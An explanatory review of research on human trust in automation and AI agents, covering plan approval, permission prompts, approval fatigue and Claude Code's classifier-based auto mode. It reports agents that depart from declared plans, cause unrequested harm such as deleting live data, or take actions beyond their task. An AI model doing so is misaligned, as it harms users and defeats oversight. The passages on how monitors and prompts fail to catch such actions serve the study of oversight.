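Later research on adaptive automation is broadly favourable. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust also developed in a healthier way when the person's state or an event triggered the change, and when the system made its adaptations transparent. But these averages cover many kinds of adaptation, and most of the benefit may come from helping overloaded people rather than from returning work to passive ones.

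### Better detection without a measure of trust

In the 1996 study, people caught more of the automation's failures after ten minutes of manual control. This would fit Lee and See's model if the manual control had corrected their overtrust, so that they watched the automation more closely. But they could also have caught more failures without changing their opinion of the automation.

Participants may have improved through practice, since ten minutes of looking for wandering pointers should make them easier to spot. Or they may have regained the habit of glancing at the meters, which had just been their own responsibility. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, favours an explanation based on attention. It reports that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. If so, practice alone is unlikely to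 explain the gain, though ten minutes of practice at the neglected task itself could be more effective than practice in general.

It is also unclear what participants could have learned about the automation during those ten minutes, because it wasn't running. If the display worked as it had in the earlier experiment, an attentive participant might have noticed that faults were more frequent than the red light had indicated, and concluded that the automation had been missing some. That would be hard to do while also steering and managing fuel. Participants could learn more directly from manual control how hard the task was and how well they did it themselves, which affects self-confidence. In the plant studies, self-confidence influenced reliance independently of trust.

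To test calibration, researchers would need to measure trust on the same scale as reliability. They could ask, "Of the next 16 faults, how many will the automation catch?" They would also need to give different groups automation of different quality. The table shows invented answers from two groups, one whose automation catches 14 of 16 faults and one whose automation catches 9.

| | Automation catches 14 of 16 | Automation catches 9 of 16 |
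|---|---|---|
| Estimate before manual control | 15 | 15 |
| Estimate afterwards, if people become more suspicious in general | 10 | 10 |
| Estimate afterwards, if people learn how good their own system is | 14 | 10 |

Detection might improve equally in the second and third rows, since people in both have reason to look more often. But people can tell good automation from bad only in the third row. In the second row, the average error still shrinks from 3.5 faults to 2.5, but people with the better automation now underestimate it by four faults in 16 and might stop using it if they had the choice.

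Such a study would need further control groups to isolate the cause. One could rest for ten minutes, another could practise on meters with no connection to the automation, and a third could watch a replay of the automation's hits and misses. If the replay improved people's estimates more than manual control did, the information would explain the improvement, and designers could supply it without making anyone do the task. Eye tracking would show whether people's gaze changed along with their trust.

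Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, measured trust and visual attention together. Over three sessions, 75 people did a tracking task while monitoring a system using alerts that were 70% reliable. Their trust based on the alerts' performance rose over time and they looked at the monitoring task less, which is the pattern Lee and See's loop predicts. Trust based on process and purpose did not rise. Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure can help people calibrate their trust, but the rise alone doesn't establish this, because trust may have risen higher than 70% reliability justifies.

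### From analysing information to choosing actions

In these flight simulations, the automation both detected faults and corrected them. If automation only points out a problem, the person must decide what to do, which may keep her better prepared for a failure. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater in degree if it did more of the work within a stage or extended to later stages. The stages ran from gathering and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out.

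For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each of several outcomes. A correlation of +1 means that each increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means that each increase went with a lower score.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person takes over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
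| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what will happen next) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus improved performance while it worked and worsened performance when it failed. The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions, where the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second correlation is less reliable than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

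Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of a situation by actively choosing what to do. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed takeover would be serious. With an AI agent, this would favour having the user write or edit the plan rather than approve a finished one, because she can approve a plan without working out the next step. However, the meta-analysis did not test plan approval, and it measured performance and awareness, not trust. A user could be better prepared to take over from an agent and still misjudge how often she will need to.

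The meta-analysis also gives little information about the size of any effect, because most of the original experiments did not report effect sizes. It instead ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly and treated the rest as ties. Jamieson and Skraaning consider its selection criteria reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that simple experiments don't reveal. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from the results.

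### When missing failures is reasonable

Calling people complacent implies that they should have been watching more closely. In 2003 Neville Moray, John Lee's former supervisor, argued that missed failures do not prove this. A person monitoring several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention optimally. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often she should look at the automated task and then find that she looks less often.

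In the 1992 report, the more reliable automation failed twice every ten minutes, and each failure lasted up to ten seconds. If a participant checks the meters at regular intervals of ten seconds or more, the chance that any one check finds a failure is 20 seconds in 600, or one in 30. With the less reliable automation, it is 70 seconds in 600, or about one in nine.

Suppose each look at the automation slightly reduces accuracy on the tracking task. If catching a failure is worth the accuracy lost to 20 looks, the participant should check the less reliable automation every ten seconds and never check the more reliable one, even though she would miss all of its failures. If catching a failure is worth the accuracy lost to 50 looks, she should check both systems every ten seconds. We therefore can't tell from detection rates alone whether a person is complacent or puts a low value on catching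 failures, and the instruction to focus on tracking and fuel gave participants some reason to value catching failures less.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to data from earlier experiments. The model assigns penalties to the way people divide their attention, and its best strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation departed further from that strategy than others, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But according to the paper, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

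The 1992 results are some evidence against the idea that people were sensibly saving effort. If the constant group had neglected the meters to concentrate on tracking and fuel management, it should have done better at those tasks. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either one. The variable group caught far more failures without doing measurably worse at its other work, so the constant group could probably have done the same. However, a study of 24 people might have missed a small difference, and participants could not have known that watching the meters more closely would interfere so little with their other tasks.

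The same uncertainty applies to people who supervise AI agents. If programmers catch fewer of a coding agent's mistakes late in a session, they may have become complacent or learned that checking rarely finds a mistake. A traveller who correctly believes that her agent gets 98% of bookings right might check only the expensive ones, so she will sometimes fly on the wrong day even though her trust is calibrated.

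## An experiment that varied user involvement in planning and execution

The plant operators and the people in the flight simulations could take over a task or leave it to the automation, but they had no plan to read beforehand. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people worked with an AI agent that wrote a plan before acting. Some participants could edit the plan, some could intervene while the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither. Because the experiment varied user involvement separately at each stage, it tests staged control more directly than the older work. The researchers expected involvement to improve people's calibration and the agent's results, but it did not reliably improve either.

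### Six tasks, three with flawed plans

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, and acted in a simulation, so it made no real payments or flight bookings. The 248 participants did six everyday tasks in random order. He and colleagues chose the tasks so that the agent's initial plan was correct for three and flawed for three.

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one main step, but the agent took only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step would have fixed this. In the credit card payment task, the user gave only the last five digits of the card number, and the plan omitted a step to look up the full number. The plan for booking a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the agent's available actions. In the run shown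 in the paper, the agent requested the same repair twice.

The other tasks were setting alarms, booking the London to Amsterdam flights and planning a week in Japan. All three plans were correct, but when carrying out the Japan plan, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people. Participants who could edit plans could also open a description of every action available to the agent. Those who could intervene in execution could approve, correct or override each action before it ran, and could have the agent repeat a step if they disliked the result. Nobody could go back to the plan once execution had begun.

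All participants had to judge the plan, including those who couldn't change it. The experiment therefore compares viewing a plan with editing it at the planning stage. It can't show whether seeing a plan improves or worsens trust calibration compared with seeing none.

Most participants used the controls they had. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene in execution changed at least one action. They specified actions by hand 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times, so a failure to use the controls can't explain the disappointing results.

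### Scoring trust as right or wrong

He and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about each stage. For planning, it was whether the user trusted that executing this plan could provide a correct outcome. For execution, it was whether she trusted that the execution process could do so. They then scored each answer against what the agent had produced:

calibrated trust in the plan = I(trust = yes, plan quality = 5) + I(trust = no, plan quality < 5)

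calibrated trust in the outcome = I(trust = yes, outcome correct) + I(trust = no, outcome wrong)

Here I equals 1 if both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise. A user therefore scores 1 for trusting something good or distrusting something bad, and 0 otherwise. The average over many answers is the proportion that were right.

Plan quality scores ranged from 1, for a plan that failed to cover the request, to 5, for one that covered it with all the necessary details. A plan that combined two actions in one step got a 2. The researchers rated the edited plans themselves. Any plan that scored below 5 counted as flawed, whether it had one wrong detail or missed the point of the request.

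An outcome counted as correct even if the agent took harmless extra actions, such as searching for flights again. A stricter measure, which required the agent's actions to match a reference sequence exactly, could make user involvement look worse than it was. When users intervened in executing the unedited television repair plan, exact matches fell from 44% to 12%, but the proportion of correct outcomes barely changed.

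Averaged over all the participants, calibrated trust was 0.50 for plans and 0.64 for outcomes.

### Repairs and damage

The table shows how often each task ended correctly, according to what the user could take part in.

| Task | Flaw in the initial plan | Neither stage | Execution only | Planning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
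| Credit card payment | No step to find the card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | A final step with no matching action | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

He and colleagues tested four hypotheses, and the data supported none of them. They expected involvement in planning to improve calibrated trust in the plan and the results of the task, and involvement in execution to improve calibrated trust in the outcome and the results of the task.

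Editing the plan helped on the currency task, which nobody completed without it, but about nine in ten of the people who could have split the step still failed to complete both transactions. All 64 people who took part only in execution got the wrong result, because the agent never proposed the missing transaction and users could not add a step.

Three tasks began with a correct plan, which editing could not improve, and average plan quality fell on all three. The harm was greatest on the alarm task, where correct results dropped from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not intervene afterwards. People may assume a plan needs editing when the interface invites them to edit it, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

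Involvement in execution significantly improved the results on only one task, the Japan trip, where users could replace the agent's itinerary with a better one. On that task, more than three-quarters of the people who could intervene still ended up with the wrong outcome.

People who could take part in both stages did best on average, but only by two percentage points over full automation. He and colleagues also report 58% for this group when they exclude plans that users had made worse. This helps isolate the effect of execution, but the overall figure of 56% is a better guide for designers, because an agent would carry out the damaged plans too.

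Along with these small gains, involvement in planning made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating, and involvement in execution required more effort. People were also less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in, which He and colleagues describe as participants having less confidence in their own decisions. In the plant studies, operators who doubted themselves relied more on the automation, so involvement could conceivably make some users more dependent on an agent.

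Calibrated trust hardly differed between the groups, averaging 0.50 or 0.51 for plans and between 0.64 and 0.66 for outcomes. The only significant difference on any single task was for the alarm plan, where people who could edit it were worse calibrated than those who could not.

Participants also filled in a longer trust questionnaire after the last task. Its parts correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose, with a further part on general trust. Involvement made no significant difference to scores on any part. The general trust score correlated strongly (0.70) with how inclined a person was to trust automation in general, so the questionnaire seems to have reflected the person more than this particular agent. People who were more inclined to trust, or who had more experience with automatic assistants, were slightly worse at judging the agent's outcomes.

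### How many people trusted the flawed plans

Because half the plans were good, an average score of 0.50 could come from people who trusted every plan, distrusted every plan or guessed at random. The published averages are enough to tell these apart for the groups that could not edit. He and colleagues did not make the calculations below, which use the rounded figures in their tables.

Everyone who had full automation saw the same plan for a given task. If the plan was flawed, only those who distrusted it scored 1, so the proportion who trusted it is one minus the group's mean score. On the currency task, for example, the mean score was 0.11, so 89% trusted a plan that was bound to fail. If the plan was good, the proportion who trusted it equals the mean score.

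| Task | Initial plan | Users who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, users trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones. Resolution, or how well trust distinguishes better plans from worse ones, was therefore close to zero. Users scored 0.51, and they would have scored 0.50 by trusting every plan.

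Users trusted 87% of the plans that mostly succeeded and 87% of the plans that mostly failed. The three plans in the first group succeeded 90% of the time on average, and the three in the second group 17% of the time. This comparison matters because users were asked whether a plan could lead to a correct outcome, so judging them by plan quality may be unfair. The credit card plan was missing a step but worked 78% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's appendix that the agent can't complete the task correctly without that step. The Japan plan had no flaws but almost always led to the wrong trip.

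All three flawed plans also belonged to tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskier. Participants trusted a plan less when they saw more risk in the task, so this should have helped them distrust the flawed plans. They still trusted the flawed plans about as often as the good ones.

The same calculation doesn't work for people who could edit the plan. After editing, some had a good plan for the currency task and others still had a flawed one, so the score combines correct trust in good plans with correct distrust of flawed ones. We can't tell from the average how often people distrusted a flawed plan. For example, the group involved in both stages scored 0.27 on this task, equivalent to 27 correct answers from 100 users. Suppose 15 of those 100 repaired the plan. If all 15 trusted their repaired plan, then 12 of the other 85 (14%) distrusted their flawed one. If none of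 the 15 trusted their repaired plan, then 27 of the other 85 (32%) distrusted their flawed one.

The individual records could settle this. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) have released the study's data and code as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"*. Across all four groups, with edited plans included, the published correlation between the quality of a plan and whether the user trusted it was only 0.06, so editing is unlikely to have made people much better at telling good plans from bad.

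The paper emphasises a different correlation, of 0.72, between plan quality and calibrated trust in the plan. He and colleagues take this to mean that users calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But if users trust nearly every plan, their trust is scored as calibrated when the plan is good and miscalibrated when it isn't. The correlation could then appear even if users couldn't tell good plans from bad ones.

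### Outcomes told users more than plans did

Users' trust was better calibrated after the agent had acted. Under full automation, 11% distrusted the flawed currency plan, but 48% distrusted the outcome, which was wrong in every case. Some users probably noticed that the agent had made one transaction when they had asked for two. They hadn't become more suspicious in general, because they judged the alarm and flight outcomes about as favourably as the plans for those tasks.

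Approving each action didn't increase this suspicion. Among people with the same unedited plan who could intervene in execution, 44% distrusted the failed outcome. Each action they saw was reasonable, and the fault was a missing action. Permission prompts are badly suited to catching omissions, because the user has to compare what the agent proposes with everything it should eventually propose.

The Japan trip shows how control can improve a result without improving calibration. Involvement in execution raised the proportion of correct trips from 6% to 23%, but calibrated trust in the outcome only moved from 0.37 to 0.38. Under full automation, between about 60% and 70% of the people whose agent had chosen the wrong trip trusted the result anyway. (The exact figure depends on how the few people with a correct trip answered.)

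The score of 0.64 for outcomes should also be compared with the score of someone who trusted every outcome, which would equal the proportion of outcomes that were correct. The next table shows this comparison, again leaving out the plans that users had damaged.

| User could take part in | Score from trusting every outcome | Actual calibrated trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
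| Execution | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Both stages | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

All the groups beat the baseline, so people had some ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones. The people involved in both stages beat it by the least. Their outcomes were correct more often, but their score didn't rise to match. With groups of about 60 people, the smaller margin could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that more involvement made anyone better at judging outcomes.

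Users could judge an outcome only by what the agent displayed. In the groups that took part in execution, the agent showed the result each action returned. The paper doesn't describe any feedback to participants on whether the finished task was right. Someone who trusted a wrong itinerary could go on to the next task believing the agent had planned a good trip. In Lee and See's terms, users saw some performance information but never got a reliable record of successes and failures.

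That makes the experiment a limited test of Lee and See's model, which predicts that involvement improves calibration only if it shows people something that differs between good and bad work. The failure of the two trust hypotheses is therefore compatible with the model. This defence would be weak if it excused every failure, so it needs its own test. Researchers could repeat the experiment, vary the agent's reliability between types of task, and tell half the users after each task whether the agent had succeeded. If those users still trusted the agent equally on every type of task, that would be evidence against the model.

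### Why reading the plan did not help

He and colleagues think the plans were too plausible. Each had numbered steps in a logical order and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Another found planning hard and mostly kept the default plans because they looked fine, though a couple "clearly needed revisiting". A third liked the numbering because it seemed to leave less room for errors. Lee and See saw this danger in concrete, well-organised presentation.

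Common sense was also not enough to spot the flaws. A human assistant who read "buy euros, then sell dollars" under one heading would do both. The plan was wrong only because this agent performed one action per main step. Participants learned that rule in a tutorial, but they had to remember it and apply it to a page of sensible instructions. The television repair plan had a similar flaw. Its last step was to tell the customer the reservation number, which was sensible except that the agent had no action for it. Users needed process information about how the agent turns plans into actions, but the plan described only the intended steps.

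Even a good plan was weak evidence of a good outcome. The agent worked from a top-rated plan in 717 cases, and the outcome was wrong in 235 of them, about a third. Nearly half of these failures came from wrong details, such as the wrong itinerary. In almost all the rest, the agent failed to produce a valid action at some step.

That failure rate averages very different tasks. In the two groups that couldn't edit, the Japan trip accounts for roughly 85% of the failures that occurred despite good plans, while the alarm and flight plans nearly always worked. A user with high functional specificity would have relied on the agent for alarms and flights and checked the trip closely. She couldn't have learned to do this from the plans, because all three were equally good.

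The Japan plan even included a sub-step in which the agent would ask the user to pick a route. In the automatic run that He and colleagues show, the agent turned the whole step into one action and picked the first route itself. A user who had read the plan carefully would have had reason to feel safer about this step, because she would have expected to choose the route.

Newer agents don't necessarily follow their plans either. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined agents that commit to a type of plan, such as a fixed sequence or a search among alternatives, and then carry it out with a general-purpose method. Across three benchmarks, only 22% to 45% of runs kept the structure the agent had declared, and long plans were especially likely to lose it. Software designed for each type of plan enforced the structure. These are not failure rates, because an agent can abandon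 its plan and still succeed. But someone who approves such a plan may be approving a course of action that the agent won't take.

He and colleagues suggest displaying, beside each step of the plan, the action that the agent expects to take. On the currency task, the user would then have seen two transactions on one side and a single purchase on the other, and could have checked the rule about steps and actions by comparing them. The display would help less with the Japan trip, where the agent could not choose an itinerary until it had seen the options, and then chose the wrong one.

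### An old model and small stakes

GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when the paper appeared in 2025, and current agents are far more capable, so the experiment's failure rates are a poor guide to the agents people use now. Its finding about human judgement may hold for longer. A better model makes fewer bad plans, but those may be even harder to spot, and users who rarely see bad plans have less reason to check for them.

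The evidence about flawed plans also rests on just three plans, however many people read them. Other flaws might have been more obvious: if a plan had booked flights to the wrong city, presumably far more than 14% of users would have objected.

The researchers paid the participants, who were crowd workers, £8.10 an hour for a session of about 30 minutes. Participants earned an extra £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct outcome, but nothing for judging the agent accurately. Under full automation they couldn't affect the bonus, so some may have answered "yes" to save effort. Saving effort can't fully explain the "yes" answers, because nearly half of the same people said "no" to the currency outcome. The researchers had also excluded 99 of the 347 people they recruited, almost all for failing attention checks.

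A simulation may involve little trust in Lee and See's sense. Their definition requires some vulnerability, and participants lose nothing if a simulated bank fails to sell dollars. The question may have measured people's predictions more than their willingness to risk their own money on them. People with more at risk and more knowledge of the work may read a plan more critically, as programmers do when they reject a coding agent's plan for their own project.

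A single session also leaves little time for trust to develop. In the plant experiments, operators' trust changed over many trials as they learned how the controllers behaved. In this experiment, people did each of six tasks once, so they had no chance to learn that the agent was good at alarms and bad at itineraries.

Each participant also had the same controls throughout. A participant could ignore her controls for the alarms and still supervise the currency exchange, but she couldn't get controls that her group lacked. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a designer fixes the level of involvement for every task, but not how well people would do if they or the agent could adjust it to the task.

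The researchers recruited enough people to detect moderate differences between groups, but could have missed small ones. The average scores for plans were so close, though, that any overall benefit from editing is probably small.

### What a yes-or-no question misses

Resolution is calculated from a yes-or-no question, which can hide differences in trust. Suppose a user feels 95% sure of the flight plan and 65% sure of the currency plan. She has noticed that something is off, but she answers "yes" to both, so her answers don't show the resolution in her trust. There are hints of this in the data. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at each stage, and confidence in planning had a correlation of 0.14 with plan quality, which is weak but more than twice the figure for the yes-or-no answers.

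Researchers in this field often measure trust with a single question. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the available methods, many have used only the trust question from Lee and Moray's four-question scale, which also covers predictability, dependability and faith. A single question is easier to repeat after every task than a long questionnaire, and it lets researchers compare trust with what the agent did on that task.

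Longer questionnaires may not all measure the same thing. Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues built a widely used scale, published in 2000, by asking people which words they associated with trust and distrust. A 2017 scale by Eric Chancey and colleagues adapts an older questionnaire to Lee and See's three bases of trust, with separate scores for performance, process and purpose.

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the two scales using data from earlier experiments in which people had answered both. The questions in each scale grouped together as its design implied, but the two overall scores were only weakly related. In one of the experiments, people who did three tasks at once reported more trust on the Jian scale than people who did two, while the Chancey scale showed no difference, so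 a researcher's conclusion could depend on which questionnaire they chose.

Most of the disagreement came from the questions about distrust. In the Jian scale, trust and distrust formed separate factors, so a person could score high on both. She might think an agent is generally good and still be wary of giving it access to her bank account. If Yamani and colleagues are right, researchers shouldn't reverse the distrust answers and add them to the trust answers. A "no" to the question in the planning experiment could then mean either distrust or only a lack of trust. Lee and See's graph doesn't separate the two, since it treats distrust as too little trust.

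The separation may partly reflect how the questions are worded. People often answer negatively phrased questions in a similar way whatever the subject, which can make these questions seem to measure a separate attitude. The HRI Scale Database, which collects expert reviews of questionnaires for research on people and robots, also criticises the Jian scale because its designers tested single words but then used full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements.

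The planning experiment used neither scale, so the dispute doesn't directly undermine its scores, but it does make the experiment harder to compare with others. If a later study finds that editing plans raises trust on the Jian scale, that wouldn't contradict He and colleagues, who found no effect on a different questionnaire. Asking people to predict how often the agent will succeed, as the flight-simulation researchers could have done, would make some comparisons easier, though the answers would capture only the performance basis of trust.

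## Approving plans and commands in Claude Code

The crowd workers who judged plans for He and colleagues had almost nothing at stake, but programmers who use Claude Code make similar judgements about their own projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Users can approve or reject its plan before the work starts, and can approve or refuse single actions at permission prompts as it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

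### Plans and permission prompts

In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, she can approve it and let an automated check review the agent's actions, approve it and review each edit herself, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

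In manual mode, the agent shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. Manual mode was the default until August 2026.

Anthropic introduced plan mode because long tasks produced dozens of permission prompts and users sometimes stopped paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) argues that approving a plan shifts a user's oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgement. The rejection rates, 39% for plans and 3% for commands, appear to support this, but they are hard to compare because a plan may cover an hour of work and a prompt a single line. For a task with one plan and 50 prompts, these rates imply an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 refused commands.

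The 3% also excludes every command that users are no longer asked to approve. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether.

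### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But if nearly all the commands are safe, a user with well-calibrated trust will also approve nearly all of them.

Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. Each of the imaginary users in this table approves 97% of prompts.

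| User | Dangerous commands refused, out of 100 | Safe commands refused, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Spots every danger | 100 | 200 |
| Spots a few dangers | 14 | 286 |
| Refuses at random | 3 | 297 |

The approval rate doesn't distinguish these users, who differ in how much more often they refuse dangerous commands than safe ones. This difference is the closest thing in their behaviour to resolution in Lee and See's model.

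Probably only a small proportion of commands are dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test in which the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. Anthropic counts those blocks as false alarms. A user who approved every such action would be right nearly every time, but one wrong approval could still destroy her database.

The same article gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. Since then, users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users' rules may have changed which commands need their approval.

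### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see how people respond to dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in a study environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

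Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other two figures in this table can be calculated from these numbers.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
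| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some of the commands may have been hard for both people and software to catch.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed flat. This resembles the complacency that researchers found in flight simulations. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. This is hard to rule out because Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

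It also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do, they could distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones slightly, but not at all if they refused 13.6%, the same share as for dangerous commands.

The setting was also artificial. The testers had nothing to lose if a command wrecked a test project, so they had less reason to read the prompts than programmers working on their own code. The study is good evidence that people can click past an obvious danger, but 13.6% may be too low an estimate for programmers whose own work is at risk.

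In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

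People can therefore use permission prompts to distinguish well between acceptable actions and ones that go too far, at least under these conditions. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions went too far, so paying attention was worthwhile. Each prompt also described the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. But whether people blocked an action did not always show whether they had detected a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but most of them may have welcomed.

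Coding agents' permission prompts are often less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks the same whether the script is harmless or destructive, so reading the prompt more carefully would not improve the user's judgement. This lack of information can't explain the testers' poor results, though, if the commands they saw were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says.

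### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem developers and researchers call approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

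Salerno and colleagues warn software designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. Repeated approval doesn't show growing trust either, because a programmer who approves her fortieth command of the morning without reading it may trust the agent no more than she did when she approved the first.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 105 of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Some careful reviewers may have given the prompts little attention because they planned to check the code later. That check can catch a bad edit, but it may not reveal that the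 agent deleted data or read a file of passwords.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. One might expect the opposite, since knowing of a problem could lower trust and lead to more checking. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both results rely on self-reported habits, and developers who pay little attention to prompts may run into more problems.

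In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do this in practice, their trust can have good functional specificity even when they skim most prompts. But the tester study suggests that a dangerous request may not stand out enough to prompt a closer look, especially late in a session.

### Harm in flagged sessions

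Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, its automated check, in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

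Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at that level or above, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so the overall rate of harm also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flag. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones, the same percentages would mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven automatic ones. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

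The users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends this practice. If it is common, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage and could look worse than auto mode sessions even if people reviewed commands well.

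### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions. On 22 October, Anthropic said most of its other Claude apps would make the same change the next week for the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the usual starting mode for Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code, on every plan.

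In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. If an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. The session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

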